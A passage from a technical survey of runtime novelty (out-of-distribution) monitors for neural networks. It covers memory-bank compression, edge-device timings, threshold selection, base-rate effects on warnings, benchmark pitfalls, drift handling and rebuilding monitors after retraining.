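| 100% | 99.1 | 98.0 | 0.60 s |
| 10% | 99.0 | 98.1 | 0.22 s |
| 1% | 99.0 | 98.0 | 0.17 s |

Reducing the bank from 25% to 1% raised the number of misclassified images only from 42 to 49 out of 1,725, at the best threshold for each. The full bank is highly repetitive. Fewer than 30% of its vectors were the nearest match for any test patch, compared with nearly 95% in the 1% coreset. Random selection did worse than the coreset at the same size, and so did keeping every second position in each direction, which lowered the AUROC to 97.6%.

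The running times fit a fixed time of about 0.17 s plus a search time that is 0.43 s for the full bank and shrinks in proportion to its size. Reducing the bank below 1% would therefore save memory but almost no time, and a faster feature extractor would reduce running time more than a smaller bank.

Building a coreset by selecting the furthest vector favours outliers. If one defective product slips into the training data, its unusual patches are likely to enter the coreset, and the monitor will accept the same defect later. A coreset also thins out crowded regions more than sparse ones. This suits a monitor that uses the distance to the single nearest vector, but it distorts the $k$-th-neighbour distance of Sun and colleagues, which depends on how crowded a region is. *REB* (2023) corrects each distance for the local density and gives steadier results than PatchCore across coreset sizes,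 while adding less than 0.1 ms.

Selection also takes a lot of time and memory. *Far Away in the Deep Space* tested coresets only up to 100,000 vectors, because building larger ones took too long. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) notes that the standard procedure assembles the whole pool of candidate patches before it selects any, so construction can use a lot of memory even when the final bank is small. Its own version builds the bank within a fixed memory limit, passing over the training images repeatedly.

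Another option is to replace the bank with cluster centres, as *PaAno* (2026) does for time series. K-means clustering minimises the average squared distance from points to their nearest centres rather than the largest distance, so it represents common patterns in more detail and may assign rare ones to a distant centre.

### Storing each vector in fewer bits

The builder can also store every vector at lower precision. *Memory Efficient Continual Learning for Edge-Based Visual Anomaly Detection* (2025) converts stored feature maps from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers, with one scaling factor and one minimum to convert them back. This cuts memory to a quarter, or 2.6 GB for the ImageNet bank.

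Product quantisation goes much further. *Hypnos* (2026), a system for continual learning on small devices, describes it in three steps:

1. Split each vector of $d$ numbers into $S$ parts of equal length.
2. For each part, prepare a codebook of $2^b$ typical values, usually the centres found by k-means clustering.
3. Replace each part with the number of its nearest codebook entry, which takes $b$ bits.

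For the ImageNet bank, splitting each vector into 64 parts and encoding each part with 8 bits reduces the vector from 8,192 bytes to 64. The whole bank then takes 82 MB. The codebooks hold $2^b d$ numbers, which adds 2 MB.

The monitor can search the bank without decompressing it. As *Fast Distance-based Anomaly Detection in Images Using an Inception-like Autoencoder* (Sarafijanovic-Djukic and Davis, 2020) explains, the monitor first calculates the squared distance from each part of the new vector to every entry in that part's codebook. It stores these distances in tables, here 64 of them with 256 values each. The approximate squared distance to any stored vector is then a sum of 64 table entries, so the search takes 82 million additions instead of 2.6 billion multiplications.

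The loss of detail matters most for small distances. Suppose the stored vector is (0.9, 0.1, 3.2, 2.8) and the nearest codebook entries for its halves are (1, 0) and (3, 3). An input with exactly the same features as the stored one gets a distance of 0.32 instead of 0. This error hardly matters for far OOD inputs, but it can hide a near OOD input that differs from the training data by a similar amount.

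Approximate search saves time by skipping most of the bank. Locality-sensitive hashing, for example, uses hash codes to pick out a limited number of likely neighbours and measures distances only to those. If the search misses the true nearest neighbour, it can only overestimate the distance, so its errors tend to turn known inputs into false alarms, whereas quantisation can err in both directions. With any of these methods, the builder should set the threshold using the compressed bank and the approximate search.

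Roth and colleagues combined product quantisation with a search restricted to parts of the bank. This lowered PatchCore's image AUROC from 99.1% to 98.0%, more than doubling the gap to a perfect score, and was still slower than the 1% coreset. On this task, discarding redundant vectors worked better than keeping all vectors and storing and searching them imprecisely. The two approaches can be combined if a bank is still too large after coreset selection.

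*Uni-RCM* (2026) drops the bank and keeps only codebooks. The first codebook approximates the feature vector, and each later one approximates what is still left over. A large remaining deviation after the last codebook points to a defect. Four codebooks with 256 entries each store only 1,024 vectors but can combine them to represent 4.3 billion. Most of these combinations never occurred in training, so an unusual input might match one by chance.

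### Stopping novel inputs early

All the methods so far run the whole network before the monitor accepts or rejects an input. *EARLIN* reads an early layer instead, so the system can reject a novel input before doing most of the computation. A small device runs the first few layers and the monitor, and sends only accepted images to a server with the full network.

The monitor keeps the half of the layer's feature maps that vary most within training images. It reduces each map by taking maxima over 4 × 4 squares, then measures the straight-line distance from the result to a single average vector for all known images. The threshold accepts 95% of the training images. The part of the network on the device ends at the second or fifth layer of a ResNet-34, or at the tenth layer of a 100-layer DenseNet, and takes up 55 to 256 KB including the monitor.

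In a test with networks trained on CIFAR-100, the device took 32.8 ms per image, communication took 186.5 ms and the server took 47.8 ms. If $\rho$ is the share of novel inputs and $q$ is the share of these that the monitor catches, the average time in milliseconds is

$$T = 32.8 + (186.5 + 47.8)\,\big[0.95\,(1-\rho) + (1-q)\,\rho\big].$$

Sending every image straight to the server takes 234.3 ms per image. With the DenseNet and shrunken ImageNet photographs as novel inputs, $q$ was 92.6%. If half of all inputs are novel, the average time falls to 153 ms. If only 1% are novel, as in the clinic with ten novel photographs in 1,000, the average rises to 253 ms because almost every image passes through both machines. The arrangement saves time only when more than about 10% of inputs are novel.

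The device sends the original image, so the server has to repeat the early layers. Sending the activations the device has already computed would avoid this, but early activations are larger than the image. In the skin network, the first layer turns a photograph of 150,528 numbers into about 800,000. On a single machine, the network could continue from where the monitor stopped. Even then, the clinic would gain little, because at most 6% of its photographs would stop early, and about five in six of these would be false alarms.

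Those false alarms are the most direct loss, since the rejected images never reach the classifier. Nimi and colleagues count a rejected novel image as a correct answer. By this measure, adding the monitor lowers accuracy from 70% to 66.5% when no inputs are novel, and correct rejections make up for this loss once about 4% of inputs are novel.

An early layer is also poorly suited to recognising a new class that shares its colours and textures with the known ones, and the tests do not cover this case. The novel images were larger photographs from TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, so they may carry the resizing artefacts that Wang and colleagues warned about. Nimi and colleagues also compared candidate layers on 1,000 images from iSUN, one of the three test sets, although they say that their method needs no OOD data. The catch rates of 92.6% to 99.3% may therefore be higher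 than a monitor would achieve when it has to recognise psoriasis.

*EARLIN* cuts the network at an early layer to choose what runs on the device. *Secure On-Device Video OOD Detection Without Backpropagation* (2025) starts from the premise that many modern detectors are too large for small devices. It instead uses a separate network in the cloud to adapt the device's detector, so the device never has to train.

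### Measurements on embedded hardware

*Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) gives timings for factory inspection on a Jetson, a small computer with a GPU, and on a Raspberry Pi 5, which has to run the detectors on its CPU. The detectors had to learn several products one after another. On the Jetson, PatchCore took 119 ms per image and DINOSaur, which also stores reference data for each product, took 91.6 ms. DINOSaur took 631 ms on the Raspberry Pi. It stored 7.1 MB per product, or about 107 MB for the 15 products of MVTec AD.

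Faster detectors performed poorly. EfficientAD took 34.7 ms on the Jetson, but its detection collapsed when it had to learn new products in sequence. DNE took 60.7 ms and detected defects hardly better than chance. IUF exceeded the Jetson's graphics memory. Training these methods also takes hundreds of passes over the data for each product, while a bank or a covariance matrix needs only forward passes.

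Some results described as "edge" results were not measured on edge devices. *EARLIN* used a computer with an Intel i7 processor and 32 GB of memory as its edge device. *Efficient Visual Anomaly Detection at the Edge* (2026), which proposes lighter versions of PaDiM and PatchCore, simulates an edge device with a desktop processor. It reports peak memory during inference separately from the size of the stored model and reference, which is useful because temporary data can make a program run out of memory even if the model fits. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (2025) measured running time on a real Jetson Nano, but its memory figure includes only the tensors stored in the model.

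### Large language models

For a large language model, memory use depends more on the number of layers and tokens stored than on the scoring rule. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token. Storing one vector per layer for each prompt, averaged over its tokens, takes 0.5 MB per prompt, or 52 GB for 100,000 prompts. Storing the vectors for every token of a single 1,000-token prompt would take 0.5 GB.

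A shared covariance matrix takes up 67 MB per layer and 2.1 GB for all 32, compared with about 16 GB for the model's weights at 2 bytes each. A single matrix for all layers joined together would need 69 GB. At one layer, the distance calculation takes about 17 million multiplications per prompt, plus a small number for each class, while the model performs roughly 8 billion for every token. If the monitor rejects a request after the model processes the prompt, no answer has to be generated, so early rejection can save much more computation here than in an image classifier.

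### Costs and failures by rule

The memory figures below are for the ImageNet budget, except in the last row. Measured times come from different networks and machines, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Rule | Memory | Time per image | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| energy of the logits | none | about 1 ms more than softmax confidence | misses novelty that does not affect the logits |
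| boxes, one per class | 16.4 MB | 0.2 ms for four small layers | accepts combinations of values that never occurred in training |
| octagons, one per class | 33.6 GB | about 60 times as long as boxes on digits | becomes too large and slow in wide layers |
| on/off patterns, decision diagram | unpredictable | 1.7 ms for 40 neurons | runs out of memory during construction |
| on/off patterns, plain list | 328 MB | 6 to 8 ms more than softmax confidence | ignores how strong an activation is |
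| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 25 MB | 6.2 million multiplications if well arranged | misjudges classes with unequal spread |
| Mahalanobis, covariance per class | 16.8 GB | 4.2 billion multiplications | has too few images to estimate each matrix |
| nearest neighbours, full bank | 10.5 GB | 3.3 ms more than softmax confidence | does not fit on a small device |
| nearest neighbours, 1% random sample | 105 MB | no measurable addition | rejects rare but known inputs |
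| nearest neighbours, 1% coreset | 105 MB | same search as the random sample | keeps mislabelled or defective training examples |
| nearest neighbours, product quantisation | 84 MB | 82 million additions | blurs small deviations |
| distance at an early layer (*EARLIN*) | 55 to 256 KB, including the early layers | 32.8 ms on a laptop-class processor | likely to miss new classes with familiar colours and textures |

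## Setting the threshold, testing the monitor and keeping it valid

To set the threshold above which a novelty score triggers a warning, the builder needs known inputs that were not used to fit the network or the monitor.

### A threshold from held-out known images

Suppose the builder has the novelty scores of $n$ held-out known images, sorted from lowest to highest as $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$. To reject at most a share $\alpha$ of known inputs, the threshold goes just above

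$$s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 100 held-out skin photographs and $\alpha$ = 5%, the threshold is the 96th-lowest score, which leaves four photographs above it. This rule needs no novel images and assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, but it does assume that future known images come from the same source as the held-out ones.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the held-out sets the builder might have drawn. With a single set of 100 images, the true rate will usually lie between 2% and 9%. With 10,000 images, the range narrows to 4.6% to 5.4%. A low false-alarm rate also requires a large set, and for $\alpha$ = 0.1% the formula has no solution with fewer than 999 images. Photographs of one patient resemble one another, so the held-out patients should be absent from the training data.

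Training images give a threshold that is too tight, because the monitor has already adapted to them. Boxes are the extreme case, because their false-alarm rate on the training set is always zero. For a single neuron, a new value falls outside the range of $n$ earlier ones with a probability of $2/(n+1)$. If a box covers 500 moles and 512 independent features, a new mole fits inside it with a probability of only

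$$\left(\frac{499}{501}\right)^{512} \approx 13\%.$$

Real features are correlated, which makes the loss smaller, but the training set would give no hint of it.

The Mahalanobis distance has the same problem in a milder form. In the earlier example with 1,500 photographs and 512 features, the average squared distance was 512 for training images and about 780 for new ones. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores, about 555, would reject nearly every new photograph. With nearest neighbours, each training image is its own nearest neighbour at a distance of zero. Olber and colleagues leave the image itself out of the search, which removes the zeros, but the network has still trained on these images and may place them closer together than it places new ones.

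### When novel inputs are rare

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low until one counts the warnings. Suppose that 1,000,000 inputs include 1,000 novel ones, and that the monitor catches 80% of the novel inputs and rejects 5% of the known ones. It raises 800 true warnings and 49,950 false ones, so only 1.6% of its warnings are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is novel and the monitor catches a share $q$ of them, the share of correct warnings is

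$$\frac{\pi q}{\pi q + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}.$$

A stricter threshold removes false alarms, but it also misses more novel inputs. The table assumes that known and novel scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, which gives this monitor an AUROC of 96%:

| False-alarm rate | Novel inputs caught | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
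| 1% | 56% | 564 | 9,990 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 273 | 999 | 21% |
| 0.01% | 11% | 109 | 100 | 52% |

When the threshold is strict enough that half of the warnings are correct, the monitor misses almost nine in ten novel inputs. AUROC and FPR95 don't show this because neither depends on how common novel inputs are.

Whether 1.6% is acceptable depends on what happens after a warning. If a nurse takes a ten-second look at each flagged photograph, the nurse examines 5% of the photographs and finds 80% of the novel ones, which is far better than examining photographs at random. The same monitor is useless if each warning stops a vehicle. The builder should therefore estimate how many warnings the people or systems that receive them can handle, derive $\alpha$ from that, and only then measure how many novel inputs the monitor catches. If a monitor combines separate alarms from several layers,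 the limit applies to all the alarms together.

### Choosing on one novelty and reporting on another

The threshold can do without novel images, but the choice of layer, pooling and scoring rule usually can't. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, propose a test with three datasets, called OD-test:

1. Train the classifier, and fit the detector's reference if it has one, on the known dataset.
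2. Choose the detector's settings, including its threshold, so that it best separates held-out known images from a first OOD dataset.
3. Freeze everything and measure accuracy on fresh known images and a second OOD dataset.
4. Repeat with every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

The methods tested included a plain binary classifier, trained to tell the known dataset from the first OOD dataset. It was nearly perfect when tested on those two datasets, but its accuracy averaged 68% on a third, against 50% for guessing. Methods with more freedom to fit the first OOD dataset tended to lose the most accuracy. ODIN, the best method for larger and more varied images, averaged below 80%.

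These detectors and networks were from 2018, but the drop reappeared when Olber and colleagues ran the same 308 combinations years later. The binary classifier scored 68% on a VGG-16 and 69% on a ResNet-50. Their own pattern detector scored highest on the VGG-16, with an average of 83%. That average includes 99% for networks trained on handwritten digits and 68% for those trained on CIFAR-100.

OD-test also reveals when a threshold chosen on one OOD dataset fails on another. Suppose known images score between 0 and 2 and the first OOD dataset between 8 and 10. Any threshold from 2 to 8 separates them perfectly, so a builder might choose 5. The detector would then accept subtler novelties that score between 3 and 4, which a threshold set from held-out known images would have caught. AUROC doesn't reveal this kind of failure because it uses no threshold. For networks trained on TinyImageNet,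 one version of Olber's detector had an AUROC of 92.9% but an accuracy of 77.6%. If the scores for known and novel images had been normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold would have given an accuracy of about 85%.

Choosing the layer on the test images by itself inflates the result, partly through luck. Suppose that 20 layers contain no information about novelty, their scores are independent, and the test has 100 known and 100 novel images. Each layer's AUROC varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of the 20 averages about 58%. If the builder also picks the direction of each score after seeing the results, the average rises to 59%. With 10,000 images of each kind, the gain from luck is below one point.

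Adding more images does not remove the other part, because it comes from choosing a layer that suits that particular novelty. The oracle results of Guglielmo and Masana therefore overstate what a deployed monitor would catch.

### What the test sets contain

The final test should cover several kinds of novelty and report them separately. OpenOOD's division into near and far sets makes this easy.

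Averaging AUROC over near and far OOD sets can change which detector looks better. In Shin and Kim's measurements on a ResNet-50, ViM did worse than maximum softmax probability on near OOD data but much better on far OOD data. ViM's average over the two was 82.3% and softmax's was 80.6%, so a builder who chose by the average would pick ViM even if they mainly expected near OOD inputs, such as unfamiliar skin conditions. The skin monitor also needs its own near set, such as photos of psoriasis and eczema taken with the clinic's cameras, because no public benchmark resembles its inputs.

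Some OOD test sets contain images of known classes. If 20% of an ImageNet OOD set shows ImageNet objects, a perfect monitor accepts most of those images, and the benchmark counts each acceptance as a miss. The monitor would then have an AUROC of 90% and an FPR95 of 19%. A worse monitor could score higher by rejecting those images for an irrelevant reason, such as the style of the website they came from. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid this problem, checking each image individually. A builder who collects OOD images should do the same, at least for those with the lowest novelty scores, because images of known classes tend to score low.

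Bitterwolf and colleagues keep their 17 sets of synthetic images out of the averages and report only how many of the sets a detector fails. Tests that look redundant can still be informative. Some detectors, for example, pass most single-coloured images but fail completely on black ones, which a camera produces when its shutter is closed.

### Novel inputs or wrong answers?

All these tests reward a monitor for recognising where an input came from. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target, and that a monitor should be judged by the errors it stops. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, they define the model's scope as

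$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

The ideal monitor accepts the inputs in this set and rejects all others. The set depends on the network, unlike an OOD label, so the monitor has to reject fewer inputs when the network is better.

One objection to OOD labels is that nobody can say where the training distribution ends. When CIFAR-10 photographs were brightened in steps, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. Any cutoff between known and OOD images in this sequence is arbitrary, but each prediction is clearly right or wrong.

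Even a perfect OOD detector misses many of a network's errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated one by using the true dataset labels, and counted how many of the network's mistakes it would reject. For novel classes, it rejected a median of less than 93% of the errors over 18 experiments, and all the errors it missed were on ordinary images of known classes. For changed brightness, blur and deliberate attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

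The argument becomes much stronger at realistic base rates. The experiments combined whole datasets, so novel images were common. In the stream of 1,000,000 inputs with 1,000 novel ones, a classifier that is 95% accurate on known inputs makes 49,950 errors on them. A perfect novelty detector would prevent only the 1,000 errors on novel inputs, about 2% of all errors.

The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on 54 combinations of network and OOD data. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out when they scored the detectors on OOD labels.

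There are good reasons to flag an unfamiliar input even when the classifier handles it correctly. Shafaei and colleagues separate the decision to reject from the prediction because a network's accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee accuracy on unfamiliar data. If the skin classifier correctly labels ten moles photographed with an unknown camera, the clinic still has little evidence about the eleventh, and it would want to know that the camera has changed. A correct result can also be luck. Guérin and colleagues accept that a classifier can never correctly label a class it does not have, but the resulting action can still be right. If the classifier labels a harmless skin tag as a mole, the patient gets the right advice, but the next unknown growth to get that label may be dangerous.

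Detecting novel inputs and detecting errors on known inputs are also different problems, and one score may not do both well. It makes sense to measure both the share of all errors that the monitor stops, on a test set that includes novel inputs at a realistic rate, and the share of novel inputs that it catches. For a system that acts without human review, the share of errors stopped should be the deciding measure, with serious errors weighted more heavily. The share of novel inputs caught also matters if people use the warnings to find new classes or faulty equipment.

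Fitting a monitor only to training images that the network classifies correctly is easy and gives a small but consistent gain. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of threshold selection that also judges monitors by how well they catch errors, points out that training sets usually contain images that the network misclassifies. A monitor fitted to all of the images learns to accept some mistakes. When Guérin and colleagues built boxes from correctly classified images only, the share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of warnings that were right stayed at 68%.

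*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land by camera, widens the model's scope to all inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. The strict definition, which requires exactly correct outputs, would reject every input because a position estimate is never exactly right.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) builds on runtime-monitoring guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, which distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the "situation representation", the model's internal representation of the scene. According to the paper, only the third lacks an established monitor. It proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features that the output layer relies on are absent, even if the image looks normal and the output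 is confident. Like Guérin and colleagues, it calls such an input out of model scope, but its test differs from theirs because an estimate can be wrong even when all the right features are present.

### Loosening a monitor that warns too often

If the false-alarm rate is too high, the builder can raise the threshold on a distance score. Boxes have no threshold, but the builder can enlarge them. To choose how much, the builder scores each held-out known image by the enlargement needed to include it, or 0 if it is already inside, and applies the rule for choosing $s_{(k)}$. In the MNIST test of Henzinger and colleagues, a 9% enlargement removed all false alarms, but that figure came from the test results, so another network needs its own value.

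Enlarging a box is suitable when known images fall just outside it and raise false alarms. When a known image lies far outside, Henzinger and colleagues take it as a sign that the training data are incomplete, and the better remedy is to add such images to the reference data. They simulated this by adding the known classes' test images to the boxes. Detection of novel classes often hardly changed. False alarms disappeared, inevitably, because the monitor was tested on the same images that had just been added. Adding images can only enlarge the boxes, so a box widened by a mislabelled image stays too wide until someone rebuilds it without that image.

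### Monitors with a guarantee

Small changes in a real environment can cause false alarms, and no held-out set covers all of these changes. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that tiny differences in lighting caused false alarms for a vehicle on a laboratory race track. Enlarging the monitor with validation data did not solve the problem.

His solution replaces each training vector with a range. The builder chooses a layer, which can be the input itself, and a limit $\Delta$ on how far each of its values may change. A verification method then calculates bounds on every monitored neuron under all such changes. Suppose a neuron computes $2x_1 - x_2$, a training input is (1, 1) and $\Delta$ is 0.1. The neuron's value is 1, but it can range from 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7 to 2 × 1.1 − 0.9 = 1.3. A box monitor stores the whole range. An on/off monitor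 with a threshold of 0.5 stores "on", but with a threshold of 0.8 it stores "either", because the range includes values on both sides of the threshold.

The resulting monitor is guaranteed to warn only when no training input lies within $\Delta$ of the new one at the chosen layer. On the race track, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At 30 frames per second, assuming independent frames, the monitor would still raise a false alarm every 27 seconds on average, compared with every five seconds before.

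The guarantee covers only false alarms. A large $\Delta$ produces ranges so wide that almost any value fits, and Cheng reports that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever warned. The limit also applies to each value separately, so a limit on pixels covers a slightly brighter picture but not one in which the mole has moved sideways, because that changes some pixels a lot.

### Learning new classes from the warnings

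A clinic that keeps receiving psoriasis photographs will eventually want its classifier to recognise psoriasis. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) describes a loop for learning new classes, called active monitoring. When the monitor warns, a person supplies the correct label. If the network was right, the warning counts as a false alarm. Once fewer than 90% of its warnings are right, the monitor adjusts its cluster centres and raises the threshold of the class concerned. If the input belongs to a new class, the system stores it. Once it has enough examples, about 5% of the usual class size, it retrains the network with an additional output and builds a reference for the new class.

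The score in this loop is a graded version of the box. For a cluster with centre $c$ and a box that extends $r_i$ from the centre in dimension $i$, it is

$$d(p) = \max_i \frac{|p_i - c_i|}{r_i},$$

so that a value above 1 means outside the box. In tests that began with about half of the classes unknown, 81% of this monitor's warnings on MNIST were right, compared with 60% for fixed boxes and 71% for a softmax threshold. It also led on three of the other four datasets. On traffic signs it reached 67%, behind the softmax threshold with 75%.

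These percentages depend on how common novel inputs were. If 81% of a monitor's warnings are correct when half of the inputs are novel, only 0.4% would be correct when one input in 1,000 is novel. The person reviewing the warnings would then spend nearly all their effort confirming that ordinary images are ordinary.

The retrained networks were also less accurate than networks trained on all classes from the start, with 97% against 99% on MNIST and 54% against 79% on CIFAR-10. Lukina and colleagues therefore keep the original classifier and use the adapted network to support the monitor. A clinic could use the loop to collect and label psoriasis photographs, then train a new classifier offline.

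Labels collected from warnings don't cover the novel inputs that the monitor accepted. In the stream of 1,000,000 inputs, the monitor accepts 949,250, of which 200 are novel. A random check of 1,000 accepted inputs has about a four in five chance of finding none of them. It is more practical to feed a few known novel examples through the system at regular intervals and check whether the monitor still flags them.

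### Slow drift

Known inputs change as lenses age, staff change and the mix of patients shifts, so a threshold that was right at launch can gradually become wrong. Suppose the average score of known images rises by a tenth of a standard deviation each month. With a fixed threshold, the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 6% after one month and to 33% after a year.

The number of warnings per week is a simple alarm for drift. A clinic that takes 1,000 photographs a week should see about 50 false warnings, give or take 14, so a week with 80 is worth investigating. The count alone doesn't show whether the cause is a new camera or an outbreak of an unfamiliar rash, so someone has to look at a sample. Labelling that sample also shows whether the classifier has become less accurate. Guérin and colleagues suggest that one could call a whole set of inputs OOD when accuracy on it falls below a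 chosen limit. This is a different task from judging single inputs, as they note, but it is the right one for detecting drift.

Resetting the threshold automatically on recent inputs is risky because the warning rate would stay at 5% however much the images had changed. If the recent inputs included psoriasis, the monitor would also gradually stop flagging it. The builder should keep the original held-out set, compare each new batch with both that set and the previous batch, and move the threshold only after a person has confirmed that the recent images belong to known classes and that the classifier still works on them.

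### After retraining or quantising the network

The monitor's reference data (the stored means, boxes and vectors) describe the features produced by one set of weights. If the builder retrains the network from a new random start, a given channel may respond to a different pattern, and the reference data no longer apply even if accuracy is identical. Fine-tuning changes the features less, but the old data can still be wrong in the directions that the monitor weights most.

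Quantising, which stores weights and activations with fewer bits to save memory and time, has a similar effect. Rounding each feature to steps of 0.1 adds an error with a variance of about 0.0008 in every direction. This is negligible in a direction where known images have a variance of 1, but where their variance is 0.0001, it raises the average contribution to the squared Mahalanobis distance from 1 to about 9. A few dozen such directions can push ordinary images over the threshold. Fitting the covariance matrix to the quantised network's own features brings the average contribution back to 1, but small deviations in those directions may no longer be detectable above the rounding error.

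After any change to the weights, the numerical precision or the way the system resizes images, the builder should run the training images through the new version, refit the reference, and set the threshold again on held-out images. The builder should also repeat the layer profile, because the best layer may have changed. Rebuilding the monitor can take longer than retraining the network. In the CIFAR-10 test of Lukina and colleagues, retraining took about four minutes and rebuilding the monitor took 41, mostly because the method for reducing the dimensions was slow. Storing the network and its monitor as one versioned file prevents a new network from running with an old reference.
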